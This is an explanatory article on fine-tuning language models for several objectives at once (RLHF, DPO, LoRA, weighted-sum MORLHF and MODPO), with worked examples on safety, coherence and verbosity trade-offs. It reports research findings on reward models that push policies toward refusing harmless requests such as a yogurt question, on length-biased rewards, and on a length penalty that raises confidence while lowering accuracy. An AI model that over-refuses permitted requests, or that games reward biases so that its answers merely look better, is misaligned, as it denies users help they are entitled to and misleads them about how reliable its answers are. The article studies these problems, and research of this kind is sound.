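# Fine-tuning language models for safety, coherence and verbosity at once: Pareto methods, their costs and their effect on safety

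## Fine-tuning a language model for more than one goal

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it on a very large body of text, mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further with selected examples and feedback to shape how it answers. In multi-objective fine-tuning, developers aim for several qualities at once, such as refusing to help with harmful requests, staying coherent and keeping answers short. Each quality becomes an objective once someone finds a way to score it.

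The objectives partly conflict. Explaining why a request is dangerous and offering a safer alternative takes more words than a flat refusal, and shortening an answer too much may remove a step that its reasoning depends on.

### Training on preferences

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, a language model is a policy: a probability distribution over responses *y* to a prompt *x*. The model generates a response token by token, so the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

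$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

θ stands for the parameters, the numbers inside the network that training changes. Fine-tuning adjusts them to make some responses more likely and others less likely.

Before fine-tuning, a language model only continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, gave the name and the dates of the presidency in two sentences and stopped.

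The first step is supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of each token in those responses. Writing good responses is slow, and people usually find it easier to say which of two responses is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons.

Much later work builds on the method that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. With about 40 contractors, they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of another 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a single number. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 31,000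 prompts to train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Reward models of this kind rest on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

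$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The resulting rewards are a rough measure of what people prefer. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and reward models were about 70% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors who had not contributed to the training data.

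A policy that simply maximizes such a score will sooner or later find responses that score well and read badly. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

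This is expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy more often gives responses that the reference model would rarely give. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

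The problem has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives two responses 50% each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1 the best policy gives the first response 73%. With β = 0.25 the figure is 98%, and with β = 5 it is 55%. So β limits how far any objective, safety included, can move the model.

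Nobody can compute this solution directly for a real model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses. Reinforcement learning approximates it, at the price of generating new responses throughout training and running several networks side by side. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids both. They solved the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

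The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between two rewards. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

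For each pair of a better and a worse response, DPO makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the reference model. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, they found DPO at least as good as RLHF. DPO is also simpler, though Lambert thinks reinforcement learning still tends to produce the better model for developers who can afford it.

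Either kind of training can change all of a network's parameters or only a small addition to them. The usual way to train only an addition is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each large parameter matrix $W_0$ and train two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product they add to it, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. A square matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288, has about 151 million entries, while two thin matrices with an inner dimension of 4 have about 98,000 between them. When these pairs of thin matrices were added to two of the matrices in each attention layer, the storage needed for one fine-tuned version of GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, not counting the shared original model. A hundred versions then take about 354 gigabytes, including one copy of the original,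 instead of 35 terabytes. This saving matters to anyone who wants many variants of one model, each with a different balance of objectives.

### Objective weights, dominance and the Pareto front

Standard RLHF uses a single reward, so the balance between goals is implicit in what the people comparing responses were told to value. Ouyang and colleagues faced this problem with requests for potentially harmful content, where helping the user conflicts with avoiding harm. They told their contractors to prioritize helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about.

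Multi-objective methods make the balance between objectives explicit. They score each objective separately, $r_1$ to $r_M$, and use a list of objective weights, *w*, to set how much each one counts. These weights are non-negative and sum to 1. With *w* = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for safety, coherence and brevity, safety counts three times as much as either of the others. The simplest approach is to train on the weighted sum of the scores, $w_1r_1 + \dots + w_Mr_M$.

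How much the choice matters depends on how much the objectives conflict, and they can conflict strongly. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on one reward at a time, then gave it normalized scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Trained only for helpfulness, the model scored 0.76 on helpfulness, −0.23 on harmlessness and −0.42 on humour. Trained only for harmlessness, it scored −0.79 on helpfulness, 0.42 on harmlessness and −0.92 on humour.

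When several scores matter, "better" needs a definition. One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no attainable model dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of results that such models reach. Along the front, the only way to gain on one objective is to lose on another. Take four imaginary models, scored from 0 to 100:

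| Model | Safety | Coherence | Brevity | Models that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 60 | none |
| B | 75 | 85 | 65 | none |
| C | 60 | 80 | 90 | none |
| D | 70 | 80 | 60 | B |

B scores higher than D on all three goals, so these scores give no reason to choose D. A is much safer than D but does not dominate it, because D is more coherent. The choice among A, B and C depends on how the goals are weighted. With *w* = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), A comes first with a weighted total of 80, followed by B with 75 and C with 70. If brevity gets the 0.6 instead, C comes first with 82. If coherence gets it, B comes first with 79, one point ahead of C.

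A model can be on the Pareto front and still be useless. For example, a model that answered every prompt with the same four-word refusal might get top marks for safety and brevity, and then no other model could dominate it. No one knows the true front for a real language model. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that better data, a better starting model or a better algorithm could always push it outward. In practice, researchers define the front relative to a training procedure, and the curve in a published plot joins the best models that one team obtained.

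### One good compromise, or a range to choose from

Papers in this field often don't clearly distinguish between producing a single model that balances the objectives well and producing a range of trade-offs so that someone can choose a balance later. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trace this distinction to older work on multi-objective decision-making, which separated a policy for one known preference from a set of policies that covers all preferences.

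A developer releasing one model to everybody usually has the first aim. Lambert describes 2026 recipes in which developers train specialist models for different skills (nine for Kimi K3) and then distil them into one final model. Users receive only the compromise the developer chose, without seeing the alternatives.

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) is an example of this blurring. It motivates its method by the diversity of human preferences, which is an argument for offering a choice. But each run produces only one model, and the algorithm sets the balance between the objectives during the run. The paper proves that the method converges to a Pareto stationary point, where no small change of the parameters improves all objectives at once. This condition is necessary but not sufficient for Pareto optimality, and it does not establish whether anyone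 wanted the resulting balance.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) explicitly pursue the second aim in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*. They seek a front of language models, each the best for its own *w*, and regard no single model as optimal. Some methods can serve either aim. Agnihotri's method, for example, maximizes one objective while keeping the others above chosen floors. One set of floors gives one compromise, and varying a floor gives a range of compromises.

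Two compromise models can be compared directly by their scores, but comparing two ranges of models requires a measure of the whole front, such as hypervolume, which is the area or volume that the front dominates.

Developers have two main reasons to want a range of balances between goals. The first is that users differ. Rame and colleagues note that some researchers have stressed harmless answers, others have asked for helpful answers that do not evade the question, and others want a model that is enjoyable to talk to. Whoever fixes the balance before training, usually an engineer, chooses among these preferences on users' behalf. The second reason is that developers often don't know at training time which reward users would endorse, and a small change in the desired balance can call for a noticeably different model. A team that can try several balances on real prompts after training will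 choose better than one that must guess beforehand.

Covering a range of trade-offs takes more compute than training for one. With three objectives, and objective weights in steps of one tenth, there are 66 possible settings of *w*. LoRA makes 66 variants easy to store, but each still needs its own training run. Most methods in this field try to cover the range with fewer runs, either by training one model per objective and combining them afterwards or by training a single model that takes *w* as an input.

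Safety is harder to offer as an adjustable setting than verbosity is. A user who asks for shorter answers is the one affected if they turn out too short, but an unsafe answer may harm somebody else. Lee and colleagues write the objective weights into the prompt as percentages, and their example asks for 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness before a question about making a bomb. Their model accepts any other percentages too. A developer who offers a range of trade-offs therefore has to know how each way of combining the goals affects safety when the other goals gain weight.

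## Scoring safety, coherence and verbosity, and where the scores conflict

Each quality needs a numerical score before it can be weighed against the others. Annotators can grade coherence and verbosity one answer at a time. Safety scores more often come from comparisons between answers, together with a yes-or-no label for harm. A program can count the words in an answer, but deciding whether the answer is too long takes judgment.

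### Grades and comparisons

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which about 200 American annotators graded 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Under the guidelines, an answer is coherent if it is clear and does not contradict or repeat itself. Verbosity runs from the most concise answer possible (0) to a long, detailed or rambling one (4). Annotators judge it against what the prompt calls for, so two answers of the same length can get different grades. For a yes-or-no question, a bare "yes" is succinct, while an answer that also restates the question and gives reasons is verbose.

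In one example in the guidelines, the task is to summarize a passage about blue light in two sentences. An answer that only copies the passage's opening sentence gets 4 for coherence, 1 for verbosity and 0 for helpfulness.

None of the five scales measures safety. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built the *BeaverTails* dataset at Peking University to do so. They took provocative questions from earlier red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful answers) and had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, answer each one several times. Annotators first checked each question-answer pair for 14 kinds of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk of any of them. They then ranked the answers to each question separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. Every safe answer had to rank above every unsafe one on harmlessness. The helpfulness ranking ignored harm, so accurate instructions for making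 methamphetamine count as both helpful and extremely harmful.

In the larger version of BeaverTails, annotators agreed on the safe or unsafe label 82% of the time. They agreed only 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful, and 62% on which was more helpful. Two people guessing at random would agree on about half the comparisons. A score for degrees of harm is therefore based on much less consistent judgments than a safe or unsafe label.

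*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) extended the scheme to 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity. It also collected single overall verdicts, for which annotators weighed helpfulness against harmlessness themselves, and compared training on these with training on separate scores. Alpaca2 trained on the separate scores beat the original Alpaca2 on harmlessness in 94% of comparisons, against 89% after training on the overall verdicts. For helpfulness, the figures were 87% and 84%. Some of this difference may be due to the training algorithms, which also differed between the two versions. For the older Alpaca1, the difference in harmlessness was less than half a percentage point.

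### What the number means

To build a reward model, researchers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a score. The score's meaning depends on the training loss. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the differences between rewards for answers to the same prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that adding any amount *f(x)* that depends only on the prompt to these rewards leaves every comparison unchanged. An answer with a reward of 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one with a reward of 2 on another.

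They instead train a reward model on human grades. It outputs five numbers for each answer, one per scale, and training minimizes the squared difference between these numbers and the grades. A predicted coherence of 3 then means the same thing on every prompt.

For harm, the PKU-SafeRLHF team trains a cost model, whose score *C* rises with the harmfulness of the answer. To the usual comparison loss they add terms that fix a zero point:

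$$-\log\sigma\big(s_1\,C(x,y_1)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_2\,C(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here *s* is +1 if annotators labelled the answer harmful and −1 if they labelled it harmless. The terms are small when harmful answers have positive costs and harmless ones have negative costs. When Ji and colleagues asked people to grade answers for safety, their boundary between safe and unsafe lay close to a cost of zero. This zero point lets a developer require a model's average cost to stay below a fixed limit, whereas comparisons alone give no natural place to set that limit.

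### Coherence hardly varies

HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, contains 10,681 prompts with two answers each, mostly from stronger models. At least three annotators graded each answer. The table shows how each scale correlates with helpfulness, where 1 means the two grades rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Scale | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Mean grade, HelpSteer | Mean grade, HelpSteer2 |
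|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 2.84 | 2.96 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 3.30 | 3.64 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.53 | 2.00 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker link between coherence and helpfulness to the stronger models. Nearly all of these models' answers are coherent, so coherence no longer distinguishes helpful answers from unhelpful ones very well, and factual accuracy matters more. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the standard deviation of the coherence grades fell only from 0.77 to 0.65, while that of the helpfulness grades rose from 0.98 to 1.27.

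Coherence scores close to the maximum provide little training signal, because a pair of answers that both get a 4 doesn't show which is more coherent. When the scores do differ, the difference may be noise. In HelpSteer2, agreement between annotators was 0.43 for coherence and 0.79 for helpfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The small spread also makes the objective weight on coherence misleading. To pick the best and worst of ten answers for DPO, the HelpSteer2 team used this combined score:

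$$0.65 \cdot \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \cdot \text{correctness} + 0.45 \cdot \text{coherence}$$

Coherence has 24% of the total weight, but if the reward model's scores vary as much as the human grades do, it would account for only about 14% of the combined effect of the three scores. A typical difference in coherence would change the total by about 0.29 (a weight of 0.45 × a difference of 0.65), compared with 0.83 for helpfulness and 1.02 for correctness.

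Coherence is still worth measuring because training can destroy it. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting from DPO's loss, the model degenerated. For a model that is already fluent, though, it makes more sense to keep coherence above a minimum during other training than to maximize it.

### Verbosity has no fixed direction

Other things being equal, a more coherent or safer response is always better, but a longer one can be better or worse depending on the reader. HelpSteer notes that executives, managers and engineers in a company may want different levels of detail in answers to the same question.

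NVIDIA's settings show that the verbosity target is largely a choice. When generating answers with their first model, Wang and colleagues set verbosity to its maximum of 4. The answers in HelpSteer2 were about three times as long, and for models trained on it they found that a setting of 2 worked better. They also left verbosity out of the combined score above. A developer who wants to optimize for brevity must decide how to reward it, for instance by subtracting a fixed amount for each word or by rewarding closeness to a target length.

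Whatever length the developer wants, the other scores may already favor longer answers. Longer answers are somewhat more helpful on average, and a reward model can learn to reward length itself. AI judges, which are language models asked to pick the better of two answers, also tend to pick the longer one. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses such a judge, therefore has a version that corrects for length.

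Length bias in reward models no longer always favors long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length (about 170 to 185 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer, with about 480 words. An unbiased reward model should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. An older model did no better than chance with the short correct answers, but usually chose the padded ones. Several newer models, whose makers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, were more likely to rank the incorrect answer above the correct one when the correct one was padded.

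Their correction works inside the reward model. They average the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score, over padded correct answers and over short correct ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *p* that stands for verbosity, scaled to length 1. Before the last layer computes the reward, they remove the part of the activation *h* that lies along this direction:

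$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

In the older model, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on a different set of prompts. Average accuracy over all five models on that set slipped from 70.1% to 69.3%. (Researchers can use the same kind of direction to steer the length of a language model's own answers.)

A reward correction that appears to work on a fixed set of answers may still fail when a policy trains against it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted up to 8 reward points per 100 tokens. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the fact itself, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80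 to 0.84. The same training without the length penalty changed neither figure, so the penalty caused both changes.

Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models already score hedged answers low. Tests by Fein and colleagues support the second point. When a correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Lamparth and colleagues looked at 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none gave enough evidence that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. Anyone who gives brevity more weight should therefore measure accuracy and confidence as well as length.

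### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

The best-known conflict is between helping the user and avoiding harm. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied how it appears in the reward model, before any policy trains on the scores. They used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons, which has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, starting from six SmolLM2 and GPT-2 models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. With three random seeds for each combination, this made 54 reward models. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward models scored the better answer higher, where guessing would give 50%.

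| Test | Helpfulness data only | Harmlessness data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that a model should refuse (XSTest) | 12 | 99 | 86 |
| Harmless requests that merely sound alarming (XSTest) | 91 | 6 | 64 |
| Dangerous requests | 0 | 96 | 42 |
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval, easy pairs) | 87 | 18 | 88 |
| Instructions with a tempting wrong answer (LLMBar, "neighbor" pairs) | 23 | 74 | 21 |

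The reward model trained only on harmlessness favoured refusal almost regardless of the request. Its 6% on harmless requests means it scored the refusal higher in 94% of cases, so a policy trained on it would learn to over-refuse. The reward model trained only on helpfulness made the opposite error.

The last row is more surprising. In these pairs the worse answer looks good but does not do what the instruction asks, and the harmlessness-only models did much better. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust against deceptive answers. But the models may simply have learned to give lower scores to answers that look helpful, which leads to the right choice in these pairs. That would also explain why the same models chose the worse answer 82% of the time on ordinary instructions.

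Joint training kept the simple behaviours, such as favouring a helpful answer to an ordinary instruction or a refusal of an offensive request. On dangerous requests and on harmless ones that sound alarming, the jointly trained models fell well short of the better specialist. Of the pairs that at least one specialist got right, the study found that the joint model also got 57% right on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. These shares make the loss look worse than it is, because the specialists tend to fail on opposite pairs. Between them they get most pairs right, so the shares are close to the joint model's plain accuracy, which was 50% on helpfulness and 61% on harmlessness.

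To look for a cause inside the networks, the study also identified the neurons (single units of a network) most active on each kind of data. The sets for helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons. Switching off the shared neurons in the joint model lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off those specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2. Copying the shared neurons' activations into the joint model from one specialist or the other tended to shift its results on harmlessness tests in opposite directions. The effect on helpfulness tests was close to zero, so the evidence that the objectives compete for the same neurons comes mainly from the harmlessness tests.

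It is unclear how far this applies to large models. In the SmolLM2 family, the joint model's accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF data was about 6 points below the specialists' average at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million and 1 point at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend.

### Conflict on a single request

Separate reward models avoid this interference in the scoring, but they can still disagree about an answer, and how often they do depends on the task. Lee and colleagues took answers from a model trained for neither objective and checked whether two reward models ranked them in the same order. In dialogue, the reward models disagreed more often than they agreed. In summarization, agreement was close to the 50% expected by chance, so a gain on one objective was a poor predictor of a gain on the other. Their method produced nearly identical summaries whatever the objective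 weights.

Even helpfulness and harmlessness do not always conflict strongly. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compares how training for each objective changes a model's parameters. The two changes were partly similar in direction, and the measured trade-off was mild.

The training data matter too. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) varies the share of training pairs in which the objectives favour different answers. When 90% of pairs conflicted, training a model with DPO for each objective and then averaging the models gave little improvement over the model before preference training. Helpfulness and harmlessness suffered more than correctness and verbosity. Removing the conflicting pairs improved the Pareto front but narrowed the range of balances users could choose from.

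One request shows what such a conflict looks like. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a prompt that asks for the home address of a US senator, with scores for two possible answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an address | 9.63 | −30.25 |
| Says that it cannot provide the information | −0.46 | 15.13 |

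The refusal is safe and takes one short sentence, but the user gets nothing. Giving the address gains 10.09 points of helpfulness and loses 45.38 of harmlessness. If *h* is the objective weight on helpfulness and 1 − *h* the weight on harmlessness, the address comes out ahead only when

$$10.09\,h > 45.38\,(1-h)$$

which means *h* above about 0.82. That threshold depends on the units of the two reward models. If someone doubled every helpfulness score, it would drop to about 0.69, although nobody's view of the senator's privacy had changed.

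Some requests leave more room for compromise than others. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) attributes the conflict between safety and helpfulness entirely to limits that the prompt sets on the attainable rewards. One prompt in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* asks for help with a phishing website, which tricks visitors into handing over personal data. An answer that declined but offered guidance on a legitimate way to proceed scored 11.81 for helpfulness and 12.31 for harmlessness. Compared with a bare refusal, it gained far more in helpfulness than it lost in harmlessness.

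A brevity objective, however, pushes the model back toward bare refusals. A coherence objective does not counter this, because a one-sentence refusal can be fully coherent. Developers who train only for safety, coherence and brevity therefore need to add a helpfulness objective, or a KL penalty strong enough to keep the model close to a reference model that already answers questions.

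## The weighted sum, with one training run for each set of objective weights

Training on a weighted sum of scores treats the total as a single reward, so each choice of objective weights needs its own training run. This takes a lot of compute, but researchers use it as a baseline for methods that need less. With a KL penalty, its ideal result has an exact formula.

### The best policy for a weighted sum

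For a single prompt, let $r_w(y) = \sum_i w_i r_i(y)$ be the weighted total for response *y*. Training tries to maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r_w(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The exact solution for a single reward carries over, with the weighted total in place of the reward:

$$\pi_w(y) = \frac{1}{Z_w}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\sum_i w_i r_i(y)/\beta\Big)$$

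To check this, take logarithms, which gives $r_w(y) = \beta\log(\pi_w(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z_w$. Substituting this into the quantity to be maximized leaves

$$\beta \log Z_w - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals $\pi_w$, so $\pi_w$ is the only optimal policy.

Each objective multiplies the reference probability by its own factor, $\exp(w_i r_i/\beta)$. An objective with zero weight has a factor of 1, so it has no influence. The exponential comes from the KL penalty. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives the corresponding formula for a family of other penalties, where a different increasing function replaces the exponential.

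Take a borderline prompt with three possible responses:

| Response | Safety | Coherence | Brevity | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full harmful answer | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 50% |
| B: curt refusal | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 20% |
| C: safe partial answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 30% |

With *w* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for safety, coherence and brevity, the weighted totals are 0.42, 0.88 and 0.86. Dividing by β = 0.25 and taking exponentials gives factors of about 5.4, 33.8 and 31.2. Multiplied by the reference probabilities, these become 2.7, 6.8 and 9.4, or 14%, 36% and 50% once they are scaled to sum to 1. The same calculation for other weights gives:

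| Objective weights (safety, coherence, brevity) | A | B | C | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no training | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.57 |
| Safety alone | 5% | 47% | 48% | 0.91 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 14% | 36% | 50% | 0.84 |
| Equal weights | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.80 |
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | 38% | 24% | 38% | 0.66 |
| Coherence alone | 58% | 7% | 35% | 0.50 |
| Brevity alone | 11% | 74% | 15% | 0.90 |

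Safety declines gradually as its weight falls. Moving 0.1 of the weight from safety to coherence multiplies the odds of A against C by about 1.3. C remains the most likely response in all three rows with mixed weights, though only barely in two, so a developer who checked only the most likely response would see no change while the probability of the harmful answer rose from 14% to 38%.

C scores at least as high as A on every objective, so no choice of weights favours A over C. The trained model still produces A because the reference model does so half the time, and the penalty discourages departures from the reference model. With weights of (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), lowering β from 0.25 to 0.05 would cut A's probability from 38% to 8%.

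Training for coherence alone makes the model less safe than the reference model, although the reward does not favour harm. Because A and C are equally coherent and the refusal is less coherent, training moves probability from the refusal to A and C, which keep their original ratio of five to three. A lower β makes this worse, pushing A's probability towards 62.5%. More generally, Lee and colleagues note that when an objective has zero weight, a policy can be optimal for the weighted sum even though another policy would improve that objective without making the others worse.

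Training for brevity alone looks almost as safe as training for safety alone, but only because the refusal happens to be the shortest response. If the harmful answer were a single phone number and the refusal came with a long explanation, A and B would swap brevity scores, and training for brevity alone would produce the harmful answer 90% of the time.

### Reinforcement learning on the weighted sum

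Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) approximates $\pi_w$ by reusing the standard RLHF procedure:

1. Train a reward model for each objective, or find another way to score it.
2. Choose *w* to suit the units of the rewards, and start the policy as a copy of the reference model.
3. Let the policy generate responses to a batch of prompts, and score each response on every objective.
4. For each response, compute the weighted total minus the penalty, $\sum_i w_i r_i - \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.
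5. Update the parameters with a reinforcement learning algorithm. The usual one is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which makes responses that did better than expected more likely and limits the size of each update.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the total stops improving. Save the model and return to step 2 with the next *w*.

Every run can use the same reward models, but each set of weights *w* requires training a new policy, so Lee and colleagues needed eleven runs to trace one Pareto front for two objectives.

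Researchers often treat MORLHF as the ideal against which to measure methods that need less compute, but a real run can fall short of $\pi_w$. Shi and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B to summarize Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and another for faithfulness to the post. MORLHF's front was generally lower than that of one of these methods, which combines the predictions of two trained models. Both methods are designed to maximize the same weighted reward, so the objective doesn't explain the shortfall. MORLHF did better in balancing harmlessness against humour.

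A run that does get close to $\pi_w$ also reproduces the faults of its reward models, so putting more weight on a safety score improves safety only as far as the score measures it. On the HH-RLHF data, Lee and colleagues found that, with every method they compared, policies with most of the weight on harmlessness refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while another harmlessness model penalized them. When the second model was used for scoring, the half of each front with more weight on harmlessness got worse on both objectives.

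### The same optimum without reinforcement learning

Zhou and colleagues extended DPO to several objectives. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), starts from the formula for $\pi_w$, solved for the weighted total:

$$\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_w(x)$$

Suppose annotators have compared responses on one objective, *k*. The Bradley–Terry model of their choices needs $r_k$ alone, so the other rewards move to the right-hand side and everything is divided by $w_k$:

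$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{w_k}\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{j\neq k} w_j r_j(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{w_k}\log Z_w(x)$$

As in DPO, the last term cancels in the comparison. Write $\rho_\theta(y)$ for $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which measures how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference model does. This leaves the following loss, in which the *w* in $y_w$ still marks the preferred response and not the objective weights:

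$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\big(\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)\big) - m\Big)\Big]$$

$$m = \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{j\neq k} w_j\big(r_j(x,y_w) - r_j(x,y_l)\big)$$

The margin *m* measures how much better the preferred response is on the other objectives. When $w_k$ is 1, the margin disappears and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

For example, suppose annotators compare a harmful answer with a refusal for helpfulness alone, and 88% prefer the harmful answer, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2. A harmlessness reward model scores the harmful answer 4 points lower than the refusal. With both objective weights at 0.5, the margin is −4. The expected loss is lowest when the whole expression inside σ equals 2, so the part that depends on the policy must equal −2. With β = 0.5, the odds of the harmful answer against the refusal therefore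 fall to $e^{-2}$, or 14%, of their value in the reference model, even though most annotators preferred the harmful answer.

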